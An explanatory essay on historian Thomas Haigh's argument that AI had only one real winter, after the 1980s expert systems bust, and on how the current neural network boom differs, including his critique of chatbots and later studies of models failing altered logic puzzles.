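# Thomas Haigh on what AI's history of boom and bust implies for the current boom

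## What is an AI winter, and what does Thomas Haigh dispute?

An AI winter is a long period in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI), and belief in it, fall sharply after a boom. Popular histories usually count two, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. People who doubt that the present boom in generative AI will last often cite them as precedents. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, agrees that the second winter happened but argues that the first did not. He made this case between 2023 and 2025 in five columns for the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists.

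### The two-winter account

Early in 1956 Herbert Simon told his students that he and Allen Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. He meant the Logic Theorist, a program that proved textbook theorems of logic. By 1960, as Haigh recounts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), Simon was predicting that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over every human function in an organization.

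The Logic Theorist was an early example of symbolic AI, in which a program manipulates symbols using explicit rules written by people. This was the dominant kind of AI from the 1960s to the 1980s. The Logic Theorist treated a proof as a path through a tree of possible steps and used rules of thumb to prune branches that looked unpromising. Such trees grow extremely fast as problems get bigger, so a method that solved a laboratory puzzle could run out of time and memory on a realistic problem. Researchers had the same problem in planning, game playing and reasoning.

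Meanwhile the field relied on very few sponsors. The largest was ARPA, a US military research agency renamed DARPA in the early 1970s. It funded laboratories at MIT and Stanford generously, without competitive review or demands for specific results. Researchers had little to sell commercially, so their funding depended on persuading a handful of officials that success was near.

Machine translation was the first area to lose its funding. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess its progress. After the panel's 1966 report found that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at higher cost than people, American funding for the area dried up.

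The British government ended support for AI research at most universities after a critical 1973 report by the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, had asked him for a personal review of the field. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer studies of how the brain works, but he opposed the ambitious research meant to join the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and he named as a central obstacle the explosive growth in the number of possibilities a program had to consider. Haigh adds, as many retellings do not, that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the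 country. If so, the report is poor evidence of what a disinterested assessor would have concluded about AI in general, though its technical criticism may still have been right.

In the usual account, these setbacks led to a slump from 1974 to 1980. The EA Forum's *AI winter*, a reference entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives those dates and attributes the slump to the British decision, DARPA's cuts to academic research and slow advances in speech recognition.

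The field recovered with the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task. Haigh describes the method in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024). A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the chain of rules back to the error and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford used this method to build Mycin, which diagnosed blood infections. The group then removed Mycin's medical rules and kept the reasoning part as a shell, which others could load with rules for another subject.

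The commercial showpiece was XCON, which turned customers' orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into manufacturing configurations. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Startups multiplied, and fear of Japan's national "Fifth Generation" computing project led governments in the United States and Europe to spend more. In the second winter, which began in about 1987, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, DARPA turned to other priorities, and the expert system companies went under. The EA Forum entry says this winter ended in 1993, but Haigh calls it a two-decade slump.

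### Where the phrase came from

The term "AI winter" is newer than the first of the periods it now describes. It surfaced in 1984, during the expert systems boom, at a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), printed in the association's magazine, contains the panel's speeches and the audience's questions.

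Drew McDermott of Yale, who introduced the panel, described a worst case for the next five years. DARPA's new Strategic Computing Initiative would fail because its autonomous vehicles did not move. Japan would get out of computing, every startup would go bankrupt, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said that "some" called this the AI winter. The term was modeled on nuclear winter, the hypothesis that soot from a nuclear war would chill the planet. McDermott said someone had asked him whether "nuclear winter" meant a cut in funding for nuclear weapons, so he was repeating an existing joke. He also thought the scenario was unlikely, even in a milder form.

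His panellists disagreed about how a winter might come. Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried less about the press than about big business. Companies were filling AI groups with people who had barely studied the subject, and Schank feared that when those groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department and research would suffer. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had designed XCON, doubted this. He thought a customer who received something useful, though less than he had hoped for, would become better informed and keep paying. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State expected an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shakeout among companies but steady government funding.

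The printed discussion does not support some later accounts, which present Schank and John McDermott as veterans of a 1970s winter who warned business that another was coming. John McDermott argued against the warning, and nobody on the panel or in the audience called any earlier period a winter.

A few remarks do mention earlier trouble. One questioner recalled that DARPA's speech understanding project of 1970 to 1975 was regarded as a failure, and that "severe retrenchment" followed in that area. Ohlander answered that most of the agency's AI program had stayed intact, though he admitted he had not been there and was relying on what others told him. Chandrasekaran considered machine translation as a possible precedent but rejected it because that work had been based on too few ideas.

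Another of Ohlander's remarks bears more directly on Haigh's claim. He ranked four possible futures, from continued growth down to Drew McDermott's worst case. In the third, disillusionment would take AI back to where it had stood four or five years earlier, in 1979 or 1980. Those were the closing years of the supposed first winter, yet Ohlander treated a return to them as milder than an AI winter. His offhand remark is weaker evidence than a funding record, and as a DARPA official he had reason to sound calm in front of that audience. Still, the panel was looking for precedents of collapse and did not find one in the preceding decade.

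### Haigh and his columns

Haigh studied computer science at the University of Manchester from 1991 to 1995, with an emphasis on AI, then earned a doctorate in the history and sociology of science at the University of Pennsylvania. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of a talk he gave at the IWM, a research institute in Vienna, names two books he wrote as lead author: *ENIAC in Action* (2016), about an early electronic computer, and *A New History of Modern Computing* (2021).

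Haigh was a student in the middle of the winter he does accept, but he remembers a department with four AI faculty, funded doctoral students and a body of techniques that seemed well established. In 1994 he helped write a profile of that group for a student magazine, and its professor, David Brée, told him that AI was mostly "thrashing around" with perhaps three islands of success. The experience may help explain why Haigh judges the state of the field by its courses, textbooks and society memberships, while other writers have looked first at the grants of a few famous laboratories.

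The columns began by accident. On his *AI History Project* page Haigh explains that a journal rejected an essay of his on how historians write about AI, and that he put the material into a short book instead. He tried out parts of it in *Communications of the ACM*, where two planned pieces grew to five:

- *Conjoined Twins* (June 2023) follows AI from the coining of the name through the 1960s, as it grew up together with computer science.
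- *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (December 2023) makes the case that the AI community grew steadily through the 1970s.
- *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (February 2024) covers the early textbooks, the expert system boom and its collapse.
- *Between the Booms* (November 2024) traces the turn to probability and the revival of neural networks while AI was out of fashion.
- *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (February 2025) sets the present boom beside the older ones.

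The book has taken longer. Haigh wrote it for MIT Press's Essential Knowledge series, until the press told him it no longer wanted anything with a strong point of view in that series. In January 2025 he told a mailing list of computer historians that MIT Press would still publish a version of about 50,000 words, under the working title *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*. Each chapter pairs a period with one well-known system, from the General Problem Solver of the 1950s to ChatGPT. In December 2025, the New Books in Science podcast listing for *Thomas Haigh on the History of “AI” as a Brand* described the book as forthcoming, with its final title undecided.

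### AI as a brand

The working title states the main idea that the columns share. John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, first used the words "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop that the Rockefeller Foundation later funded. In Haigh's view, the phrase was from the start a brand for winning research support. McCarthy later gave another motive, which Haigh quotes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides for a 2023 talk. McCarthy wanted to avoid association with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, because he would otherwise have had to accept its founder, Norbert Wiener, as a guru or argue with him.

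Under the AI brand, a program that stacked imaginary blocks could pass for a step towards a thinking machine. Haigh argues in *The History of AI*, a later set of slides, that whether work was called AI depended more on who paid for it and where it was done than on its technical content. In 1968 a team programming a robot at the Stanford Research Institute published a route-finding method called A\*, and its creators became prominent in AI. Edsger Dijkstra had earlier devised a closely related method, which nobody called AI. ARPA counted its speech recognition program of the 1970s as AI, while IBM did not apply the label to its own, more statistical work on the same problem.

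Neural networks are the largest case. A neural network is a system of weighted connections that are adjusted by training on data, so nobody has to write the rules. The best-known early one was Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s. Its crude 400-pixel camera fed 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. During training, the machine strengthened or weakened the weights so that its answers fitted the sample images better. McCarthy's proposal had listed "neuron nets" among the workshop's interests, but the researchers who came to lead the field preferred symbols. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few patterns a network with a single layer of weights could recognise. By the 1980s the leading textbooks ignored neural networks, except for one that dismissed them in two sentences.

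Work on neural networks continued, much of it in engineering and psychology departments, under names such as "pattern recognition" and "machine learning". According to Haigh, specialists in neural networks had little wish to join a community that had shut them out and whose name the winter had tarnished. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat every rival in a major image recognition contest, and investors followed. In 2023 Haigh wrote that AI referred "almost exclusively" to neural networks. These include the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. So what is now called AI is largely a technology that the field had excluded when the name lost its value in the late 1980s.

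The computer industry normally replaces a tired label with a new one, as it did when "electronic data processing" gave way to "management information systems", but Haigh argues that the name "artificial intelligence" returned because of science fiction. Films, novels and games had made artificial intelligence familiar to almost everyone and led people to expect that it would be rational, powerful and possibly murderous, whereas "machine learning" and "large language model" sound technical. Haigh remarks that if someone warned that large language models will kill us all, people would ask how exactly. His 2023 slides posed the link to science fiction as a question, but by 2025 he was "convinced". He offers no direct evidence about why companies or researchers changed their vocabulary, so his explanation remains a plausible conjecture.

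Haigh calls AI a brand but does not mean this as an accusation of fraud, and his slides carry the heading "Not Pejorative". He studies the history of capitalism and takes brands seriously. He says that every discipline is in a sense a brand, including his own, though AI is unusually vague about which methods it covers. His tone is less neutral in UWM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his university's announcement of a talk that November, which calls AI an "overhyped intellectual brand" but grants that the brand has lately come to stand for technologies with broad application.

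Haigh argues that there was no AI winter in the 1970s, when membership of the ACM's special interest group on AI rose steeply. He says the only real winter followed the collapse of the expert system boom at the end of the 1980s. The current boom shares the name and promotional style of the earlier ones but differs in its technology, funding and use.

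## Did AI collapse once or twice?

Haigh's case against a first AI winter rests on two sets of figures from his December 2023 column in Communications of the ACM. One is the membership of SIGART, the ACM's special interest group on AI, whose bulletin carried much of the field's news and research abstracts in the 1970s. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, the year the Lighthill Report appeared, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after the worst years of the supposed first winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, and by the end of that period one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

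The other figures come from Google's Ngram Viewer, which charts how often a phrase occurs in a large collection of digitised books. "Artificial intelligence" became steadily more common from 1970 to 1980. Its growth had stalled for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period most histories call a golden age.

There is other evidence of growth. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977. Haigh counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977, and AI researchers founded a national association in 1979. Almost any branch of computing would have grown somewhat in this period, since American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 a decade earlier. But SIGART grew much faster than the ACM, so the expansion of computing probably doesn't explain all of AI's growth.

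Haigh thinks so many people remember a winter in a growing field because of who wrote its history. Any slowdown at ARPA hurt its few favoured laboratories most, and their researchers and graduates were the most likely to give keynotes and write memoirs. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many universities that had never had a large ARPA contract to lose. This would explain why people remember a slump at a few famous places as a slump across the whole field, but it does not show how bad the slump was.

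The figures don't either, because they measure interest, and an AI winter is also a fall in funding. People could join SIGART for its bulletin without doing AI research, and both books attacking AI and books praising it added to the word count. Haigh calls his figures a first step and concedes that the elite laboratories may have suffered.

### What happened to the money in the 1970s

DARPA's annual spending on AI in the 1970s would be the obvious check, but *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American government support for computing, gives annual federal figures for AI only from 1984 to 1988. For the 1970s it gives a judgment instead, which mostly supports Haigh. In 1969 Lawrence Roberts took over the DARPA office that paid for computing research and gave AI its own budget line, which brought closer scrutiny. Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford had to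 write more interim reports and show more tangible results, but the flow of money to them did not "cease or even diminish much". This judgment is weaker evidence than an audit would be, because the history relies largely on published accounts and interviews and makes little use of the agencies' own records.

The best evidence against Haigh comes from *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's AI effort. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, demanded milestones, deliverables and a military use from every project. By his own account, a delegation of AI researchers told him that his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions. He cut basic research in AI and held the computing office's total budget flat until he left in 1977. Basic research's share of that office's budget fell from about 60% at the start of the 1970s to 42% in the 1980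 budget. DARPA's total funding, in constant dollars, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976.

These numbers cover an entire office and an entire agency, and AI was only part of each. Federal spending on all mathematics and computer science stagnated from the late 1960s to the mid-1970s, so AI researchers were not alone in facing tight funding. Heilmeier also supported AI work that looked practical, such as developing Lisp machines, computers built to run the programming language most AI researchers used. Roland describes a forced move from open-ended research towards applications, which was painful for the people who had enjoyed the earlier arrangement but was not a collapse.

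Speech research is the clearest case of lost funding. Starting in 1971, DARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech, and it planned a second five-year project. One program, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY, came close to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had settled in advance exactly how to test the programs, and some DARPA managers concluded that the effort had failed. DARPA cancelled the second project and did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

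In *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, Garvey (2018) accepts that the first winter happened and draws on the memories of people who lived through it. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled that DARPA felt duped by researchers' growing promises and cut some contracts worth two million dollars a year "to almost nothing". Edward Feigenbaum called the period the end of Eden. Both men worked at Stanford in the 1970s, so these are the kind of memories Haigh thinks have misled historians. They may still be accurate about particular contracts, but they are hard to reconcile with the National Research Council's view that Stanford's funding held up, and only the contract records could settle the point.

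The two-winter account also makes the Lighthill Report a cause of the American cuts, but the report at most added to existing pressure. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research with a direct military use, in November 1969, more than three years before the report came out. (Haigh dates the restriction to 1973.) Congress soon repealed it, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. According to the National Research Council, the Lighthill Report did lead the department to set up a panel on DARPA's AI work. DARPA then moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. But Saul Amarel, a prominent AI researcher, maintained that the report "didn't affect this country".

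The case for a 1970s AI winter is stronger in Britain. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) recounts that a grant from the Science Research Council helped establish Edinburgh's AI department in the 1960s. The department was therefore vulnerable when the council lost faith in AI. The size of the cut is hard to establish because the council paid for AI out of its computer science funds, according to an overview that accompanies the online copy of the *Lighthill Report* (1973). Finding a yearly total would probably require adding up individual grants.

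Later correspondence gives some idea of how Edinburgh fared. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) cites a 1982 review of British AI in which Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. The centre had evidently survived, though not in the condition they wanted. Lighthill wrote that autumn that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university reorganised the work and Donald Michie moved to the sidelines. He was defending his own report, and the reviewers' call for an upgrade casts some doubt on his claim.

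The evidence for the 1970s supports a narrower claim than the title of Haigh's column makes. Interest in AI did not collapse, and the research community grew quickly. British researchers did suffer a setback, and some elite American laboratories lost money or the freedom to spend it as they liked. Whether total spending on AI fell is unknown. AI had not lost its standing with the American military. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that in 1981 the Defense Science Board, a panel of civilian advisers, placed AI second in a ranking of technologies.

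### How the 1980s boom collapsed

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project, with a budget of about $500 million, to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers able to run AI software. Feigenbaum had advised the planners and praised the project at its launch in Tokyo. According to Garvey, Feigenbaum then toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn of the threat from Japan. The Japanese were doing basic research and had no plans for a commercial product, but in a 1983 book Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued that Japan meant to become the world's dominant industrial power and that the United States needed a large national project in reply.

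Governments and companies acted on the warning. DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. The European research program ESPRIT received $1.5 billion over five years, and Britain's Alvey project received $500 million. Thirteen American corporations formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC).

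MCC was the home of Cyc, which Haigh calls the most ambitious project of the era. Expert systems covered narrow specialities, whereas Doug Lenat wanted to give a program enough everyday knowledge to learn everything else by reading. He estimated that writing this knowledge down would take about 2,000 person-years. Haigh attributes 400 researchers and $500 million to Cyc, but those figures are probably for the whole MCC consortium. The project failed to produce a single consistent body of knowledge. In 1994, as MCC fell apart, Cyc moved to a private company, which has since expanded it to 30 million rules.

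Private investment followed public funding. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator 2026) reports estimates that investment in expert systems was roughly $1 billion in 1985 alone. Peter Hart, who co-founded one of the start-ups, remembered that a new one seemed to appear every week. The start-ups sold consulting, ready-made systems and software shells without a knowledge base.

Buyers then found that expert systems were expensive to maintain. The best-known example was XCON, the configuration system at the computer maker DEC, which started with 480 rules. As Haigh relates in his February 2024 column, it replaced a long process of review and testing and shortened deliveries by months. But an expert system's rules go out of date when products and practices change, and someone has to find and rewrite them. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining the rules and infrastructure of its internal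 expert systems.

DEC could afford this. If each of those people cost $100,000 a year, a round number for illustration, the bill would have been about $6 million, well below the $40 million a year that DEC claimed to save. At the same rate, a company that hoped to save $2 million a year and still needed a dozen specialists would have spent $1.2 million on them. Such people were scarce, and the boom had pushed up their wages. Many companies had bought software to replace experts and then learned that they had to hire new experts to maintain it. Shells sold badly for a related reason. As Senator points out, most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting the knowledge, and a shell contained none.

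The market for AI hardware failed separately. Start-ups, two of them from MIT, sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp. Sun Microsystems and others made general-purpose workstations that improved quickly and cost far less, and buyers switched. This competition would have put the Lisp machine makers out of business even if expert systems had worked perfectly.

Strategic Computing had a different weakness in that each of its applications combined several technologies that researchers had yet to perfect, so a delay in one could hold up the whole system. DARPA had promised the Air Force an assistant for pilots, the Army a self-driving vehicle and the Navy a battle management system. Computer vision progressed more slowly than planning software, and at the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on the vehicle. It then turned its computing research towards fast numerical calculation. Roland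 argues that no plan could have coordinated parts that did not yet exist. He also credits the program with useful components, including a logistics planner that the American military used in the 1991 Gulf War.

Funding continued after the goal was abandoned. DARPA's accounts show that Strategic Computing spent just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, almost exactly what the agency had promised. By the National Research Council's figures, total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $257 million in 1987 and $274 million in 1988. Federal spending was therefore still rising a year after the date usually given for the start of the second winter, which began with customers and investors. Funding for basic research fell sooner, with DARPA's share dropping from $44 million to $36 million in 1988.

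Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which store records in linked tables. The two technologies started in much the same way. Sceptics doubted that either was practical, university and industrial laboratories built impressive prototypes, and start-ups with close university ties sold the results as software platforms. Yet relational databases became standard equipment for businesses, and Oracle, which sells them, is one of the most successful companies in the world. The difference Haigh stresses is that most buyers of expert systems could not build up the skills to use them well. The comparison shows that early hype and a rush of academic start-ups do not by themselves doom a technology. It cannot prove a general rule, because it covers only two cases and was made with the outcome already known.

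### How deep the winter was

The measures that rose in the 1970s fell steeply after the 1980s. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in Google Books surged during the boom, and in the late 1980s "expert systems" was just as common. Both then dropped, and by 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak and was still declining. This clear drop is a strong point in Haigh's favour, because it answers the objection that word counts are too crude to detect a winter.

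Haigh reports in his November 2024 column for Communications of the ACM that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its 1986 peak to a low around 1999. It did not fully recover until the early 2010s. This fits his two-decade slump better than the EA Forum's end date of 1993. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010. Government funding eventually shrank too, with the DARPA budget for basic AI research and other work falling from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996.

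The word counts probably exaggerate the decline in actual work, since many people kept using their methods but stopped calling them AI. American patents in AI and related techniques rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, according to the National Research Council, though some of that rise came from a change in the rules on patenting algorithms. A 1997 review estimated that organisations were still running more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems.

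### What the winter did not stop

Universities kept teaching AI. The 1991 model curriculum that the ACM helped write made AI and robotics one of ten subjects for every computer science student, though it gave them only nine lecture hours. Haigh has found no evidence that courses disappeared or that established AI professors left in large numbers. The harm fell on younger people, because grants became harder to win and openings for doctoral students and postdocs became scarcer. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh takes this as a warning that his evidence, mostly from American and British sources, may not hold elsewhere.

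Rule-based software also survived after expert systems failed as a product. In the 1990s vendors sold the basic idea of an expert system as "business logic", and programmers used it in network security. Oracle and other companies added rule processing to their successful database products.

IBM's speech work had never been labeled AI, so it had little to lose when AI's reputation fell. Fred Jelinek's group stopped trying to encode the rules of language and instead calculated how likely one word was to follow another, using those odds to work out what a speaker had probably said. The method needed a great deal of text, much of which came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe needed all night to process one sentence. Computers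 became cheaper, and by about 1992 statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in much of language research. DARPA kept funding speech recognition into the late 1990s. Dragon Systems, which won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986, released a dictation program for personal computers in 1997 with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

The most important advance in neural networks came just before the crash. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train a network with several layers of weights by tracing its errors backwards and adjusting each weight according to its contribution to the error. This overcame the main limitation of the single-layer machines that Minsky and Papert had criticised. Bell Labs used the method to read handwritten digits, at first with data from the US Postal Service, and by 1996 its networks were part of commercial machines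 that processed bank cheques. Neural network researchers started their own annual conference in 1987, the usual date for the start of the winter. Haigh notes that by the 2010s this conference was much larger than the main AI association's meeting.

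## How does the present boom differ from the one that collapsed?

The neural networks that researchers developed outside AI during the winter are the basis of most of what companies now sell as AI. Haigh compares this newer kind with the older one in a table in his February 2025 column for Communications of the ACM. In paraphrase, it runs:

| | 20th-century AI | 21st-century AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Huge hype | Even greater hype |
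| Computers | Needs the fastest | Needs the fastest |
| What the name covers | An arbitrary set of technologies | An arbitrary set of technologies |
| Connection to human cognition | Loose | Loose |
| Setting | Mostly academic | Mostly commercial |
| Money | Governments | Investors |
| Approach | Symbolic | Neural networks |
| Main technique | Search guided by rules of thumb | Statistical prediction |
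| Origin of the rules | People write them | The system trains itself on masses of data |
| Place of the knowledge | Explicit code | Spread over connection weights |
| Use | Rare outside the laboratory | Wide, on big technology platforms |
| Usual criticism | Empty hype | Too powerful, biased, and under the control of a few rich owners |

The middle column covers several decades, and it fits the 1960s better than the expert systems boom, which is the one that collapsed. That boom also had many private investors and business customers, and they were the first to leave, so the move from government to private money doesn't make the present boom safer. The rows on where the rules come from and how widely people use the systems are more relevant to why the last boom failed.

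### The differences that bear on the collapse

Expert systems were expensive because people had to write the rules and keep rewriting them. Each buyer had to pay for its own rules, since the expert-system shells sold in the 1980s contained no knowledge. Neural networks learn from data instead. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $100 million to train, but the developer pays this cost and can spread it over millions of customers. Those customers get a pre-trained language model that already contains a great deal of knowledge and can serve many purposes.

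Buyers also need less skill. Most customers never learned to use expert systems well. In the 2010s, companies packaged neural networks into online services and code libraries that programmers could use with only a vague idea of how the algorithms worked.

The difference Haigh stresses most is that the new methods, unlike most products of traditional AI, "proved both generalizable and practical", as he writes in his November 2024 column for Communications of the ACM. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students took neural networks to Microsoft for a summer project, and within months the networks matched a speech transcription system that the company had worked on for over a decade. In 2012 AlexNet beat programs whose specialised algorithms had taken years to refine. Other networks won contests in screening molecules for possible drugs and in recognising traffic signs. Older AI had few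 such successes, and the techniques its programs used to master chess were of little use for anything else.

Two of Haigh's other examples show that a technology can be general and practical and still lose money. IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, answered questions by statistical matching rather than handwritten rules, yet IBM lost billions trying to build a healthcare business on it. Amazon lost tens of billions on its Alexa voice assistants. The change of technique therefore removes one cause of the 1980s collapse, the cost of writing and maintaining rules, but companies can still fail to find profitable products.

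### What a shared name can predict

On his *AI History Project* page, Haigh finds "very little technical continuity" among the technologies called AI since the 1950s, and as little continuity in their uses and funding. The linguist Emily Bender, whom he cites as a critic of AI hype, argues in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. If Haigh and Bender are right, the failure of expert systems is weak evidence that language models will fail, because the argument that AI will probably collapse again treats it as a single thing with a track record. IBM's statistical speech recognition is a better technical precedent for language models, and it prospered through the AI winter under another name.

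The name "AI" may be better evidence about how people will react to a disappointment. In the 1990s the label's bad reputation made grants harder to win for good and bad AI research alike. Today the label covers chatbots, protein folding and driverless cars, so a failure in one could again hurt the others. TWiT's *Why "Artificial Intelligence" Is Mostly a Marketing Term*, a machine-written summary of an interview Haigh gave in January 2026, attributes to him a related warning that the language of AI creates expectations that are hard to meet.

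### Engines of bullshit

Haigh respects neural networks in general but is scathing about chatbots. He calls language models "engines of bullshit", using the word as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did in *On Bullshit* (2005). Frankfurt meant confident speech by someone who does not care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to pay attention to the truth in order to hide it.

Haigh thinks the term fits because a language model only adds one plausible word after another. When its training text on a subject is plentiful and consistent, its answer is probably true, so ChatGPT could reliably name the first American president. But when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it did not search the web or consult a database, and on rarer questions it wrote equally confident sentences containing outdated or invented facts. The lawyer Steven Schwartz submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT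 had made up. After the opposing side challenged them, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it made those up too.

Haigh blames part of the trouble on the AI brand, because people who expected the logical, factual computers of science fiction trusted a system that was neither logical nor factual.

This is a fair description of a model trained only to imitate text, because such training rewards a true sentence and a false one equally if both are typical of the text. It fits newer models less well, because developers now also use reinforcement learning, which can reward a model for correct answers, and chatbots can look things up. Haigh anticipated some of this when he noted that chatbots were becoming the user interface for systems that work by quite different methods.

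Haigh also doubted that a technology so good at faking intelligence would be the best foundation for true intelligence. AI companies pointed to their models' scores on exams designed for people. He answered that the models had seen many similar questions in training, and he devised a test to show this.

### The Monty Hall test

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the other two hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a swap. The contestant should accept. The first pick is wrong two times in three, and in those cases the remaining closed door must hide the car.

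ChatGPT explained this correctly. Haigh then changed a word or two at a time so that switching became pointless or harmful, and each time ChatGPT recommended switching:

- **The host offers the open door.** Switching guarantees a goat, but ChatGPT gave that door a two-thirds chance of hiding the car.
- **The open door reveals the car.** Both closed doors now hide goats, and ChatGPT still put the chance of a car behind the other one at two-thirds.
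- **All three doors hide goats.** ChatGPT advised switching to improve the chance of winning a goat.
- **There are two cars and one goat.** The host has revealed the goat, so both closed doors hide cars, yet ChatGPT claimed that switching would help.
- **The contestant wants a goat.** Staying wins one two times in three. ChatGPT recommended switching in order to win the car.
- **There are only two doors.** The host reveals the goat behind the second, so the contestant already has the car. ChatGPT advised trading it for the goat.

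These failures are serious because anyone following the logic would notice that a visible goat cannot be a car. The test is small, though, and Haigh does not say which version of ChatGPT he used or how many times he asked each question. He also did not try the altered puzzles on people.

### Altered puzzles since then

Larger studies found the same weakness in later models. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used "unpuzzles", familiar puzzles with the difficulty removed. Every model did worse on these than on the originals, including the newest "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 logic puzzles. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often repeating a memorised solution that no longer applied.

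*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) compared nine models with 100 people on 30 pairs of riddles. In one pair, the real riddle has a cowboy ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick. The models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones right.

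Memorisation seems to explain much of the gap. When a model had memorised a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. But the researchers ran all nine models with extended reasoning switched off, so the scores probably understate what they could do.

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested models from eight developers with reasoning switched on and off. The models averaged 0.96 on textbook probability exercises and 0.59 on counterintuitive problems. Reasoning generally helped with the counterintuitive problems, on which ChatGPT 5.4 in thinking mode scored highest, at 0.84.

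One of their problems is a disguised Monty Hall problem in which the contestant should stay. Two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, and the contestant wants one particular sheep. The host, who cannot tell the sheep apart, opens an unchosen door that hides a sheep, which turns out to be the unwanted one. If the contestant's door hides the wanted sheep, the host had to reveal the unwanted one. If it hides the car, the host could have revealed either sheep and would have revealed the unwanted one only half the time. The contestant's door is therefore twice as likely to hide the wanted sheep as the car. Several models recommended switching.

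The same study partly supports the charge that models are indifferent to truth. When the researchers added a wrong answer to the question, and a faulty justification that one of the models had written earlier, accuracy fell for every model, by an average of 34%. Reasoning did not clearly help. But bad arguments can mislead people too, so the result shows that models are easily misled but doesn't explain why.

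Those models are older than the best ones of autumn 2026. *Darmok* (2026) gave seven championship cryptic crosswords to Google's Gemini 4, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, three times each. Every complete answer they returned was correct. Cryptic clues are designed to mislead, but they are not altered versions of familiar puzzles. The trick questions in SimpleBench are a closer match. Claude Fable has scored 81.9% on them, close to the human baseline of 83.7%, which comes from only nine people. So the weakness Haigh found lasted well over a year after his column, though it has probably shrunk in the newest models.

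### His judgements against the record

Failing an altered puzzle shows that a model sometimes relies on memory when it should reason, not that it cannot reason. The evidence that models can reason has grown quickly. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model of that name scored 98% on the hardest part (Tier 4) of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI.

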